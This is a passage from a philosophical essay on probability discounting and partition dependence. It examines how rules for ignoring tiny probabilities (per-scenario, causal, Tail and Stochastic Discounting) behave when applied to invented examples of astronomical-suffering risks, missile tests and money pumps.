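The number of items on a list can influence an estimate even if the estimator has no view about any of them. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's estimates were biased towards equal probabilities for all the possibilities in the partition they were given. They call this partition dependence. They attribute it to people starting with the same probability for every listed possibility, as someone with no information might, and then adjusting too little for what they know.

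One can write this as a weighted average. If a person truly believes that a possibility has probability p, and the partition has K parts, she reports

λ(1/K) + (1 − λ)p

where λ is the weight she gives to equal shares. The distortion can be serious for rare events because 1/K may be far larger than p. Suppose she believes that astronomical suffering has a total probability of 0.1%, a fifth of t, and λ is only 1%.

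| Partition offered | Number of parts | Reported total for astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering, or none | 2 | 0.60% |
| Four families, or none | 5 | 0.90% |
| Twenty variants, or none | 21 | 1.05% |

All three totals are above t, although her underlying belief is well below it. The value of λ is invented, and someone used to thinking about one-in-a-million chances may not start from equal shares. But dividing the possibilities into only two parts would not protect her, because equal shares would then give astronomical suffering a probability of 50%.

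Letting people give a range instead of a single number doesn't remove the bias. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which untrained people gave a lower and an upper probability, and both bounds still depended on the partition. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, use a weighted average of this kind to derive a simple method for reducing partition dependence, and report preliminary evidence that it works.

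### Checking the sum against a direct estimate

An estimator shouldn't rely on one list of routes, because a long list can inflate the sum, an incomplete one can shrink it, and the two errors may not cancel. She can first estimate the probability that at least one route happens, before reading a list, and then estimate each route and add them up.

It is better still if different people make the two estimates, because earlier answers can influence later ones. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model this influence in experts' answers and offer a way to estimate and correct both this carryover and partition dependence. With the simple weighted average above, answers from two different partitions are enough to recover the underlying belief. The reported totals of 0.599% with two parts and 0.899% with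 five differ by 0.3 percentage points, while the equal-share totals of 50% and 80% differ by 30. Dividing 0.3 by 30 gives a λ of 1%, which makes the underlying probability 0.1%. Real answers would be much messier, and the calculation assumes that λ is the same for both partitions.

If the direct estimate and the sum disagree, comparing them can help explain why. Suppose the direct estimate is 0.4% and the routes sum to 1%. Both figures can be right only if, whenever any route happens, 2.5 happen on average. The estimator can ask whether that is plausible given what the routes have in common. If it isn't, either listing the routes inflated the sum or she forgot some of them when she made the direct estimate. She can test the first possibility by dividing the good futures as finely as the bad ones, and the second by looking for routes on the list that she hadn't considered before.

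She may still have a range of 0.4% to 1%, and that range is probably too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give bounds they are 98% sure contain the true value, 20–50% of the true values fall outside. Someone who maximizes expected value would make the same choice anywhere in her range. With a possible loss of one million units, her expected loss is between 4,000 and 10,000, so she gives up 100 units for the precaution. A discounter who applies the threshold to the total takes the precaution if her figure is 0.51% and refuses it if her figure is 0.49%, and a change in the list could shift the figure by more than that.

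## Applying the threshold to each scenario

The simplest way to use a discounting threshold is to compare it with the probability of each outcome separately. Kosonen calls this rule Naive Discounting. An agent drops every outcome with a probability below t, rescales the others so that they sum to one, and then prefers the option with the higher expected utility. In symbols, X ≿ Y if and only if EU(X)_pd ≥ EU(Y)_pd, where ≿ means "is at least as preferred as" and "pd" marks an expected utility calculated after probability discounting. Written out, that quantity is

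EU(X)_pd = Σ p_X(o) · u(o) / Σ p_X(o)

where both sums include only the outcomes whose probability is at least t.

If each route to astronomical suffering counts as a separate outcome, the rule becomes per-scenario discounting, and the discounter in the invented example ignores all twenty variants. Her discounted expected utility without the precaution is then (0.99 × 0)/0.99, or 0, so she won't give up 100 units for the precaution. She would if all the variants counted as one outcome.

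### What counts as an outcome

Naive Discounting gives different answers because it doesn't define what counts as an outcome. Kosonen's outcome individuation problem develops an objection by Beckstead and Thomas, who think that when every outcome is below the threshold, it isn't clear what ignoring them all would mean. Both sums in the formula would then be zero.

Their clearest example is the prospect of living x more happy years, where x is a random number between 0 and 1. Any exact length of life has a probability of zero. Expected utility theory uses an integral instead of a sum, which gives an average of half a year, but a discounter ignores every outcome and has none left to average. Kosonen makes the same point with a perfectly sharp dart that lands somewhere on a board where every point has a different value. She considers letting the agent lower her threshold until some outcome counts,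 but this can't help when every outcome has a probability of zero. She also notes that a discounter might dismiss such cases as rare in practice.

A forum post, *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, suggests merging neighboring outcomes before discounting. For example, an agent with a threshold of 0.5% could group the possible lengths of life into intervals. She would discount every one-day interval, since each has a probability of about 0.27%, but no two-day interval, since each has about 0.55%. So she would need a rule for how wide to make the intervals.

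She also couldn't keep merging outcomes until every group reached t, because then she would ignore nothing. The thousand quadrillion happy days that the stranger promises Pascal would have to join some group, and if each group kept the average value of its members, that unlikely promise would influence her choice as much as it does under expected value. She has to stop merging when the outcomes become too different. Lengths of life have an order, so she can tell which ones are close together, but an extortion threat and a programmer's slip have no such order unless she ranks them by how bad they are, which is a different method of discounting.

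### Splitting a catastrophe until it disappears

Suppose a catastrophe has probability q, and an agent divides it into n equally likely versions. Each version has probability q/n, which is below t whenever n is greater than q/t. So she can make any catastrophe disappear by describing enough versions of it. With t at 0.5%, the numbers are small:

| Probability of the catastrophe | q/t | Fewest equal parts that make it disappear |
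|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 20 | 21 |
| 50% | 100 | 101 |
| 99% | 198 | 199 |

The twenty routes have a combined probability of 1%, so dividing them into three equal parts would be enough to put each part below t. The agent would keep two halves of 0.5%, because a probability equal to t counts. The four families and the twenty variants both exceed the three parts needed. In the last row, the remaining 1% chance of a good future is above t, so the agent would keep it, rescale it to 100%, and treat an almost certain catastrophe as impossible.

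When the variants are not equally likely, the agent may ignore only part of the risk. If one variant had a probability of 0.6% and the other nineteen shared 0.4%, she would count only the first. After rescaling, her expected loss would be about 6,020 units instead of 10,000. She would still pay 100 for a precaution against all twenty variants, but she would pay nothing for one that blocked only the nineteen, even though it would prevent an expected loss of 4,000.

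Expected value avoids this problem because multiplication distributes over addition. If a catastrophe of value u has parts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

p₁u + p₂u + … + pₙu = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)u = qu

Splitting the catastrophe into more scenarios makes each one less likely, but as Barrington points out, their probabilities have the same sum however an agent divides them. With a threshold, the total can depend on the division, because the agent discards scenarios that fall below the threshold before adding up the rest.

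Someone who discounts each scenario separately can worry less about a danger after learning more about it. As her list grew from one item to four and then twenty, the estimator who started from equal shares reported a higher total probability of astronomical suffering, but the average probability per item fell from 0.60% to 0.225% and then to about 0.05%. Per-scenario discounting therefore leads her to ignore the entire risk once the list has four items.

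*Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, a post on the same problem for existential risks, says it would be "mad" to ignore a high overall risk because it can be divided into many tiny ones, but finds it hard to see how Naive Discounting can avoid this. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) conclude that thresholds for ignoring risks have no place in a theory of how people should decide. They argue that such a threshold will either recommend ignoring risks that matter, such as the certain death of a person, or be unusable by ordinary people with limited information.

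Using the ignored outcomes to break ties doesn't solve the problem. The agent who declines the precaution is choosing between 0 and −100, so the tie-breaking rule never applies.

### Boris and Doris

Barrington's main example shows that these results can arise even when the agent hasn't chosen a silly description. Two military commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a new missile. They are moral absolutists who believe no benefit can justify killing civilians, and Barrington represents this by giving any such killing a value of minus infinity. The threshold is 0.3%, and each missile has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning and hitting a building. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. If Doris's does, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 people inside or one with 101.

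| | Boris | Doris |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a malfunction | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Possible numbers of deaths | 100 | 99 or 101 |
| Probability of each number | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Compared with t = 0.3% | above | below |
| Expected deaths | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Verdict on the test | forbidden | permitted |

The infinite value isn't essential. Suppose each death has a value of −1,000 and a successful test is worth 10. Both tests then have an expected value of about −390, since the 0.4 expected deaths contribute −400. A discounter still assigns −390 to Boris's test but assigns 10 to Doris's.

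Barrington stresses that Boris and Doris are in two different situations, not one situation described twice. Each description is right for the person it belongs to, so declaring one partition correct cannot remove the discrepancy. Barrington therefore considers this worse than an ordinary partition problem.

A discounter might reply that 99 deaths and 101 deaths are close enough to count as one outcome, "about a hundred deaths". Then the test is forbidden for Doris too. But the buildings could contain 50 and 150 people, which leaves the expected number of deaths at 0.4. The discounter would then have to decide whether those outcomes are also close enough. Grouping outcomes by value wouldn't combine them either, if more deaths are worse.

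Doris's case also gets worse with more buildings. Suppose her missile has a 99% chance of malfunctioning and hitting one of 331 buildings, all equally likely to be hit and each with a different number of people inside. The probability of hitting any particular building is just under 0.3%, so she ignores all 331 outcomes. She then rescales the remaining 1% chance of a safe test to certainty.

### Lowering the threshold for finer divisions

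If finer descriptions make each probability smaller, the threshold could be lowered in proportion. Doris divides a malfunction into two parts, so her threshold might be 0.15%, half of Boris's. Both of her outcomes would then count, and she would cancel the test. In the s-risk example, dividing t by twenty would give 0.025%, and every variant would count.

Barrington responds with a third commander, Morris, whose missile has a slightly lower chance of killing 100 people, say 0.29%, which is just below the 0.3% threshold. Morris may therefore ignore the danger and test the missile. Now suppose someone offers him one of 400 equally likely prizes, each with a different value, if the test succeeds. Each prize has a probability of about 0.249%. Every outcome, including the malfunction, is now below 0.3%, so Morris ignores them all and has nothing left to evaluate.

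The proposed fix is to lower the threshold until the prizes count. But the malfunction is more probable than any single prize, so if the threshold is low enough for the prizes to count, the malfunction counts too, and Morris must cancel the test. He may fire the missile if he gets nothing extra, but not if a successful test also wins him a prize, even though the prizes make the missile no more dangerous and can only make the test better.

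The same thing can happen with s-risks if an agent divides the good futures more finely. Suppose she describes 400 equally likely kinds of good future, each with a probability of 0.2475%, and four families of bad ones at 0.25% each. All of these are below the threshold t. If she lowers t only until something counts, to 0.25%, she keeps the four families, ignores all 400 kinds of good future, and rescales the probability of astronomical suffering from 1% to 100%. If she lowers t by another 0.0025 percentage points, to 0.2475%, everything counts and the probability returns to 1%.

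She could avoid this by first dividing the future into good and bad, and setting the threshold before she divides either part further. But this again treats one partition as special, and she needs a reason for choosing it.

### Thresholds relative to the most probable state

A threshold could instead depend on how probable the other possibilities are. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, defends theories on which some moral considerations take priority over lesser ones, however many people the lesser ones would benefit. On his rule, as Barrington describes it, an agent ignores a state if it is too improbable compared with its most probable alternative. If any state has a probability above zero, the agent will still consider at least one, because the most probable state can't be too improbable compared with itself.

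This rule also has an advantage over a fixed threshold, because dividing every possibility into the same number of equal parts doesn't change the ratios between them. Suppose an agent ignores any possibility less than 0.5% as probable as the most probable one. If astronomical suffering has a 1% chance and a good future has a 99% chance, the ratio is about 1.01%, so she takes the suffering into account. If she divides both into twenty equal parts, the probabilities of the parts are 0.05% and 4.95%, and the ratio is still about 1.01%.

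The difficulty comes when she divides one side more finely than the other. In Barrington's example, a safe state has a probability of 0.998 and a state in which the agent violates a duty has a probability of 0.002. With a relative threshold of 0.003, she ignores the violation. If she then splits the safe state into two equal states of 0.499, the violation is about 0.004 times as probable as either of them, so it now counts and the act becomes forbidden. Dividing the good outcomes has made a negligible danger count, which is the reverse of the problem with a fixed threshold, where dividing the bad outcomes makes a danger disappear. Because she can divide the safe state as finely as she likes, she can end up forbidding acts with almost no risk.

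The invented s-risk example shows how little division this takes. The relative threshold here is 0.5% of the most probable possibility.

| Kinds of good future | Probability of each | Cut-off | Families (0.25% each) | Variants (0.05% each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.495% | ignored | ignored |
| 2 | 49.5% | 0.2475% | counted | ignored |
| 10 | 9.9% | 0.0495% | counted | counted |

An agent using Lee-Stronach's rule therefore has to describe good and bad futures in equal detail. That might be possible for a coin or a die, where symmetry shows which cases are alike. It is much harder to say whether "a peaceful settlement of the galaxy" is as detailed a description as "an AI system whose goals a programmer accidentally reversed".

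### Dividing scenarios by cause or by agent

All these difficulties would disappear if there were one correct way to divide scenarios. The most promising candidate is to divide them by causal mechanism, the process that brings about the suffering.

There is a good case for dividing risks by cause. Causes are facts about the world, so an agent can't gain or lose a risk by rewording it. Someone deciding whether to drive thinks about brake failure and drunk drivers, not collisions with red cars or blue cars, because color has nothing to do with why cars collide. Dividing by cause would also stop an agent from splitting one offer of ten happy years, as Beckstead and Thomas imagine, into the many slightly different forms those years could take. It would treat Boris and Doris alike, because the same malfunction would kill people in either of Doris's buildings. It also fits how people learn about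 and prevent disasters. Evidence about computer memory affects the probability that a cosmic ray reverses an AI system's goals, and error-correcting memory prevents that without stopping anyone from making threats. Above all, a discounter could identify the causes before she knew which division would give the answer she wanted.

But causes can be described at many levels of detail. Cosmic rays and programmers' slips are separate causes of a reversed goal, a reversed goal is one cause of a near miss, and near misses and threats may both result from building very powerful AI. In the invented example, these descriptions could correspond to probabilities of 0.05%, 0.25% and 1%, and only the last is above t. All of them are correct, so applying the threshold to causes doesn't settle which level to use. At the most detailed level, the whole risk would be discounted, since a cosmic ray can strike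 any of billions of memory cells and each strike would count as a separate, very unlikely cause.

In a variant of the missile example, Boris's missile has one possible fault, with a probability of 0.4%, and Doris's has two, a guidance fault and an engine fault, each with a probability of 0.2%. Any of these faults would make the missile hit the same kind of building and kill 100 people. Which part fails makes no difference to the people in the building, but a threshold of 0.3% applied to each cause forbids Boris's test and permits Doris's. An engineer could even make a missile test permissible by replacing one fault with two that are each half as likely, without making anyone safer.

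One reason to divide scenarios by the agent responsible is that moral and legal judgments usually concern what particular people did. A threat or an act of cruelty has someone responsible for it, which an accident may not. A person deciding whom to restrain may reasonably ask how likely each candidate is to cause a catastrophe.

But responsibility is harder to assign in the published scenarios. Suppose AI systems would directly cause thirteen of the twenty variants, including all five near misses, and people would cause the other seven. The total probability is then 0.65% for AI systems and 0.35% for people, so the agent ignores the routes that people cause. If she instead blames the near misses on the people who built the systems, AI systems cause eight variants and people cause twelve. The totals become 0.4% and 0.6%, so she ignores the routes that AI systems cause. Whether she would pay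 for a precaution against only one of these groups therefore depends on whom she blames for a programming error, even though the error is equally likely either way.

Applying the threshold to individual agents causes an even bigger problem. In Sotala and Gloor's scenario of privately owned planets and galaxies, suppose again that each of eight billion owners has a one-in-a-billion chance of inflicting widespread cruelty. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one owner does so is about 99.97%. Each owner's chance is a hundred thousand times smaller than Buffon's threshold, so someone who applies that threshold to each owner would ignore a nearly certain disaster.

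A defender of natural divisions could combine the two approaches, or use whatever categories the relevant science uses. That would be reasonable for nuclear reactors, where engineers have decades of records and broadly agree on the main ways a plant can fail. For s-risks there are no records, the categories overlap, and some routes are still unknown. If someone discovered that a danger she had attributed to one cause really had three, each a third as likely, applying the threshold to each cause could lead her to stop worrying about it, even though the suffering would be just as likely and just as bad.

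## Grouping scenarios by how bad they are

A programming error and an act of extortion are very different causes, but they may lead to equal suffering. An agent could therefore group routes by how bad they are, regardless of cause. The threshold would then apply to the total probability of a given amount of suffering, so nobody could push a risk below it by dividing its causes more finely.

### Outcomes that are equally bad

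Kosonen calls the simplest version of this idea individuation by preference. Two outcomes are different if and only if the agent prefers one to the other. Someone who likes an apple exactly as much as a dollar treats them as a single outcome and adds their probabilities. In the invented example, every variant causes a loss of one million units, so an agent who cares only about the size of the loss treats them as one outcome with a probability of 1%, which she does not discount however many variants she lists.

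In 1991 the philosopher John Broome proposed a similar principle, individuation by justifiers, on which two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The two principles give different results when an agent's preferences don't match her reasons. Suppose she has a whim that makes a catastrophe seem slightly worse to her if it starts on a Tuesday. She would have to separate the Tuesday catastrophes from the rest under individuation by preference, but not under Broome's principle, because the day of the week gives her no reason to prefer one catastrophe to another.

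Broome's principle can also separate outcomes that an agent would group together. If it is rational to think that cruelty makes suffering worse, the principle separates cruelty from an accident that causes the same suffering, even for an agent who is indifferent between them. In the invented example, the ten variants involving threats or sadists would then form one outcome and the other ten another, each with a probability of 0.5%, which is just enough to count. One more morally relevant difference could divide both groups into outcomes that fall below the threshold.

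Neither principle helps when the routes differ slightly in badness. Suppose the twenty losses run from 999,991 to 1,000,010 units, one unit apart. Both principles again count twenty outcomes, each with a probability of 0.05%, because a difference in the amount of suffering is a good reason to prefer one outcome to another. The agent ignores them all and declines the precaution. Differences of about one part in a million have reduced the expected loss she counts from 10,000 to zero. Two real catastrophes would almost never be exactly equally bad, so a rule that merges only equally bad outcomes would seldom merge any.

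### Ignoring the extremes

An agent might instead limit the total probability she ignores. Pruss (2022) considers this charitable reading of discounting for a game in which every payoff has a negligible probability, as on Kosonen's dartboard. The agent ignores improbable payoffs only until their combined probability reaches the threshold. But Pruss points out that this rule doesn't determine which payoffs she should ignore first.

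The order in which an agent drops variants matters a great deal. Suppose the twenty variants cause losses of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 units, with their probabilities and t unchanged. The expected loss is then 0.105. An agent who may ignore 0.5% in total can drop ten variants. After rescaling, her expected loss is about 0.078 if she drops the ten mildest and about 0.028 if she drops the ten worst.

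Beckstead and Thomas provide an order with a rule they call Tail Discounting. The agent ranks a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and ignores both ends of the ranking. She proceeds as follows:

1. For each outcome, she finds the probability of getting something at least as bad. If this is below t, the outcome is in the bad tail.
2. She finds the probability of getting something at least as good. If this is below t, the outcome is in the good tail.
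3. She treats outcomes in neither tail as "normal", and compares prospects by their expected value given that a normal outcome happens.
4. If two prospects tie, she uses the ignored outcomes to choose between them.

The formula is the same as for Naive Discounting, except that both sums include only the normal outcomes. An outcome can be included even if its own probability is below t, as long as the outcomes at least as bad have a total probability of t or more, and so do the outcomes at least as good.

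For the twenty losses, only the bad tail matters, since a future with no loss has a probability of 99%.

| Loss | Probability of exactly this loss | Probability of a loss at least this bad | Compared with t = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05% | 0.05% | below |
| 19 | 0.05% | 0.10% | below |
| 12 | 0.05% | 0.45% | below |
| 11 | 0.05% | 0.50% | equal, so it counts |
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.55% | above |
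| 1 | 0.05% | 1.00% | above |

The agent ignores the nine worst losses, from 12 to 20 units, and keeps the other eleven, which total 66 units. Her expected value is −(66 × 0.0005)/0.9955, or about −0.033. If she had grouped the outcomes by exact utility, she would have ignored all twenty losses, and her expected value would have been 0.

This simple version has a flaw at the edge of each tail. Kosonen gives a pair of prospects that reveals it:

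| | Nothing | $10 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| Prospect B | 49% | 49% | 2% |

B is better, because it moves 1% of the probability from $10 to $100. But with a threshold of 3%, the agent ignores the $100 prize in both prospects. Under the simple rule, A is then worth 5/0.99, or about $5.05, and B is worth 4.9/0.98, or $5. She prefers A because B has more of its probability on the prize she ignores.

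The agent can fix this by cutting exactly the same probability from each end of every prospect. If the outcomes beyond some point have a total probability of only 2%, she cuts the missing 1% from the next outcome. A and B then have equal values of about $5.11, so the tie-breaker applies and she chooses B. For the twenty losses, this version removes the ten worst variants instead of nine and gives about −0.028, the same as the order that starts from the worst.

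The refinement also makes small differences in badness matter less. When all twenty variants cause a loss of exactly one million, the whole risk counts under the simple rule, at −10,000. When the losses run from 999,991 to 1,000,010, only eleven of the variants count, at about −5,525. The refined rule gives about −5,050 in both cases. Either way, the agent accepts a loss of 100 units to take the precaution, which she would not do if she grouped by exact utility.

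### Capping the worst outcomes

Kosonen formulates a related rule, Stochastic Discounting, which treats the extreme outcomes as less extreme than they are instead of removing them. Its absolute form measures each outcome from a neutral level of zero and handles losses and gains separately.

For losses, the agent starts with the mildest one and multiplies it by the probability of losing at least that much. She then takes the extra loss involved in moving to the next mildest and multiplies it by the probability of losing at least that much. She continues in this way until the probability falls below t, and ignores every further increase. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the values of the losses from mildest to worst, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the probabilities of an outcome at least as bad as each, the result is

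EU(X)_neg = q₁u₁ + q₂(u₂ − u₁) + … + qₘ(uₘ − uₘ₋₁)

where m is the last loss for which q is at least t. She does the same for gains, starting from the smallest, and adds the two results. As in Tail Discounting, she breaks ties by comparing undiscounted expected utilities.

In the example, each step adds one unit of loss. The probabilities of losing at least 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11 units fall from 1% to 0.5% in steps of 0.05 percentage points. They add up to 8.25%, which gives −0.0825. Treating each of the nine worst routes as a loss of 11 units gives the same figure. Both rules single out the same nine routes, but capping their losses still counts their probability and most of their badness, whereas cutting the routes ignores both.

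This is a reasonable approximation when the worst outcomes are not much worse than the others. She would give up as much as 0.0825 for a precaution against all twenty variants, about four-fifths of what an expected value maximizer would give up.

### Losing the cases that matter most

The approximation is useless when outcomes differ by many orders of magnitude, as possible futures for a galaxy might. Suppose the variants cause losses of 10¹, 10², 10³ and so on up to 10²⁰ units, with the same probabilities as before.

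| Rule | Losses of 1 to 20 | Losses of 10¹ to 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −0.105 | −5.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Threshold applied to exact utilities | 0 | 0 |
| Tail Discounting, simple version | −0.033 | −5.6 × 10⁷ |
| Tail Discounting, equal cuts | −0.028 | −5.6 × 10⁶ |
| Stochastic Discounting | −0.0825 | −5.1 × 10⁸ |

The worst variant now contributes 90% of the expected loss. Under Stochastic Discounting, the agent treats it as a loss of 10¹¹ instead of 10²⁰, and her total expected loss is about 110 million times smaller than without discounting. Under the simple version of Tail Discounting, her total is about a billion times smaller. Grouping by badness keeps the 1% total probability that per-scenario discounting lost, but removes the extreme cases that produced nearly all of the expected suffering.

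A discounter may accept this, since she adopted a threshold to stop remote extremes from dominating her choices. But the threshold can also lead her to choose the wrong precaution. Suppose she can afford only one of two equally expensive precautions. The first blocks the nine worst variants and leaves a 0.55% chance of losing between 10 and 10¹¹ units. The second blocks the eleven mildest variants and leaves a 0.45% chance of losing between 10¹² and 10²⁰ units.

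An agent who maximizes expected value would block the nine worst scenarios, which removes all but a billionth of the expected loss. A discounter who follows either rule would block the eleven mildest. That leaves a 0.45% chance, which is below t, so she treats the future as safe. Blocking the nine worst would leave a 0.55% chance, which is above t, so she would still count some loss, although only about half a unit under Stochastic Discounting. The tie-breaker can't change her choice, because half a unit of loss is worse than none, so the options aren't tied.

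Beckstead and Thomas call the general problem threshold timidity. In its negative form, a catastrophe just below the probability threshold is never worse than a harm just above it, however vast the catastrophe and however slight the harm. They don't think this is tenable. Limiting how bad an outcome can be avoids this implication, but makes an agent very willing to gamble with catastrophes. Tail Discounting agrees closely with expected value when the probabilities are moderate, as with a coin toss.

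It also affects s-risks and extinction differently. A forum *Summary* of Kosonen's work on the far future explains that an agent who ignores the best and worst extremes won't ignore extinction. Extinction ranks between a flourishing future and one full of suffering, so if each of those is probable enough, extinction counts as a normal outcome, however improbable it is itself. Astronomical suffering is at the bottom of the ranking, so it counts only if the total probability of suffering on that scale reaches t.

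### How other dangers change what counts

Both rules rank an option's possible final outcomes, so the weight they give one danger depends on unrelated ones. Kosonen notes that an agent who thinks she has a non-negligible chance of going to heaven can't dismiss the stranger's promise to Pascal, because a reward as good as the one he offers is no longer improbable overall. The same holds for suffering. Suppose there were a separate 0.5% chance that wild animals on distant planets already suffer as badly as in the worst of the twenty variants, with a loss of 20. No precaution on Earth could affect them, but the probability of an outcome that bad would rise to 0.55%, so a follower of Stochastic Discounting would count all twenty variants in full.

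Beckstead and Thomas object to this kind of dependence in every theory that resists both fanaticism and intransitivity. They find it strange that the importance of creating lives here should depend on what might happen in galaxies beyond anyone's influence. A defender could reply that an agent should care about how the whole world turns out, and that other parts of the world affect how bad the whole is. That may justify some dependence, but it is harder to see why a possible disaster light-years away should decide whether a threat on Earth deserves any attention.

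Stochastic Discounting in its absolute form also needs a zero point. Kosonen illustrates this with a 2% threshold and a choice between $1 for certain and a gamble that has a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise pays $10. An agent with no money ignores the loss and takes the gamble. An agent with $2,000 is certain to have at least $1,000 even if she loses, so she counts the loss and takes the dollar.

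For an altruist, the corresponding figure is the value of the whole world, perhaps including its history. If she learned that past lives had been much happier than she thought, the world's total value might stay positive even after a catastrophe, and she might then have to count a small risk that she had previously ignored. Kosonen compares this with the objection that, if we judge populations by their average welfare, research into ancient Egypt could affect whether people should have children today. Tail Discounting finds the tails using only a ranking of outcomes, so it has no zero point. Kosonen also formulates versions of both rules that measure outcomes from a baseline.

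### Cibinel's dilemma

Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that accepting the two rules, with these oddities, gives little real protection against fanaticism. Any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, including Tail Discounting, produces either verdicts much like the fanatic's or cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

A proof in Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) shows why the two faults are hard to avoid together. The usual examples compare a certain outcome with a tiny chance of a vast one, but real choices seldom look like that. A voter's candidate, for example, has a fair chance of winning whether or not she votes, and her vote changes that chance slightly. Someone deciding whether to fund work on extinction risk is in the same position. If it seems fanatical to accept a sure loss for a one-in-a-trillion chance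 of preventing a disaster, Tarsney thinks it should seem just as fanatical to accept that loss to reduce the probability of a disaster from 50% by one part in a trillion.

A thorough opponent of fanaticism should therefore limit the weight she gives to small changes in probability, as well as to small probabilities. In the negative form, there must be some modest harm and some small probability p such that she would rather move a probability of p from a better outcome to a worse one than suffer the harm for certain, however much worse that outcome is and however probable it already was.

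Such an agent can end up choosing what she knows to be worse. Suppose an invented lottery has 250 equally likely tickets, each with a probability of 0.4%, and the agent ignores probability shifts that small when the alternative is one certain unit of suffering. At the start, she faces 250 units whichever ticket comes up. Someone offers to reduce her suffering by one unit on every ticket if she lets him add a million units to ticket 1. She accepts, because the trade spares her a certain unit of suffering and shifts only 0.4% of the probability to a worse outcome. He then makes the same offer for ticket 2, and for each remaining ticket in turn.

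| Trades accepted | Suffering on tickets already used | Suffering on the other tickets | Chance of the extra million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 250 | 0% |
| 1 | 1,000,249 | 249 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1,000,248 | 248 | 0.8% |
| 125 | 1,000,125 | 125 | 50% |
| 250 | 1,000,000 | – | 100% |

After 250 trades, she faces a million units of suffering for certain, and she preferred each new option to the one before. But she also prefers 250 units for certain to a million for certain, so her preferences form a cycle.

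Tarsney's general proof needs only three assumptions: preferences should not be cyclic, a better certain outcome is preferable to a worse one, and any outcome could be at least slightly worse. The last assumption can hold even if there is a limit to how bad suffering can be, as long as one more miserable day always makes things slightly worse.

A follower of Tail Discounting avoids the cycle. With t at 0.5%, she accepts the first trade because she ignores the single bad ticket, which has a probability of 0.4%. She refuses the second because the two bad tickets together have a probability of 0.8%, so she would have to count them, and the extra million would add thousands of units to her expected loss. But by refusing, she gives full weight to a shift of 0.4 percentage points, which is what the thorough opponent of fanaticism wanted to avoid.

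She would also give weight to far smaller shifts. Suppose a catastrophe of 10²⁰ units has a probability of 1%, and a precaution would lower that probability by one in a trillion. The reduction is worth 100 million units to her, so she would accept a certain loss of almost that much to obtain it. An agent who maximizes expected value would do about the same. If the catastrophe had a probability of 0.4% and nothing else was as bad, she would give up nothing to eliminate it. Discounting s-risks by total probability therefore leads her to disregard even large reductions in the total while it is below t, though even minute reductions can determine her choices once it is safely above t.

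A discounter could reply by making the threshold depend on the context, but Cibinel argues that this leads back either to near-fanatical judgments or to cycles. She could also accept the cycles. Tarsney considers cyclic preferences a serious drawback, though he concedes that someone who disregards only differences smaller than 10⁻¹⁵ need not have any cycle with fewer than 10¹⁵ steps and would be hard to exploit.

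She could also say that she never objected to acting on small changes in probability. An outcome with a 1% chance is a real danger, and it may be reasonable to give up something for any reduction in that chance, whereas she ignores dangers below the threshold. This position is coherent and seems the best defense of the rule. But it loses one of the attractions of discounting, which was that people would not have to make large sacrifices for tiny changes in the probability of outcomes with vast stakes. Tarsney thinks nearly every case of practical interest involves such changes.

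Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should neither require it nor require its opposite. They could allow an agent to have incomplete preferences, so that she neither prefers a certain modest harm to a tiny risk of a vast one, nor prefers the risk, nor is indifferent between them. Others still want a theory that gives definite verdicts against fanaticism. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, objects that fanaticism favors actions that almost certainly won't work, and supports a moderate alternative.

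### Hiding a loss inside a larger gamble

Both rules also violate Independence, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. It requires an agent who prefers X to Y to also prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is identical.

Kosonen shows how a discounter breaks this rule. Option A gives nothing for certain, and option B is a coin toss that wins $1 or loses $1,000,000. Any sensible person prefers A. Now suppose the agent has a 98% chance of receiving $1 whichever option she picks, and a 2% chance of getting the option she picked.

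| | 98% | 1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble containing A | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Gamble containing B | $1 | $1 | −$1,000,000 |

With a threshold of 2%, a follower of Stochastic Discounting ignores the 1% chance of the loss. The gamble containing A is worth $0.98 to her and the one containing B is worth $0.99, so she now prefers B. Tail Discounting with a threshold of 1% gives the same result, with values of about $0.99 for the first gamble and $1 for the second. The size of the loss makes no difference, so she would still choose the coin toss for an extra 1% chance of a dollar if it threatened astronomical suffering instead of a lost million.

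Her change of mind exposes her to a money pump, a series of offers that leaves an agent worse off by her own standards. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses such cases to show that an otherwise rational agent pays for something she could have kept for free, even though she knows in advance which choices she will face.

Here the agent starts with the gamble containing B, and she knows in advance that a trader will make two offers. She can pay him a small fee now to keep the gamble. If she refuses and the 2% event then happens, he will offer to exchange B for A. She knows she would accept, because she would then face only a coin toss between winning $1 and losing $1,000,000. Refusing to pay the fee therefore amounts to holding the gamble containing A. She prefers the one containing B, so she pays. Yet if she had refused both offers, she would have had the same gamble without paying the fee.

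She could avoid the loss through what decision theorists call resolute choice, which means making a plan and keeping to it. She would plan to refuse both offers and would still refuse after the 2% event. Kosonen finds this untenable, because the agent would then be choosing a 50% chance of losing a million dollars over a certainty of losing nothing. Kosonen adds that the loss can be made as large as one likes, and its probability after the 2% event can be almost 100%. With s-risks, a resolute agent could end up keeping to a plan that makes astronomical suffering nearly certain, when she could still prevent it by giving up almost nothing.

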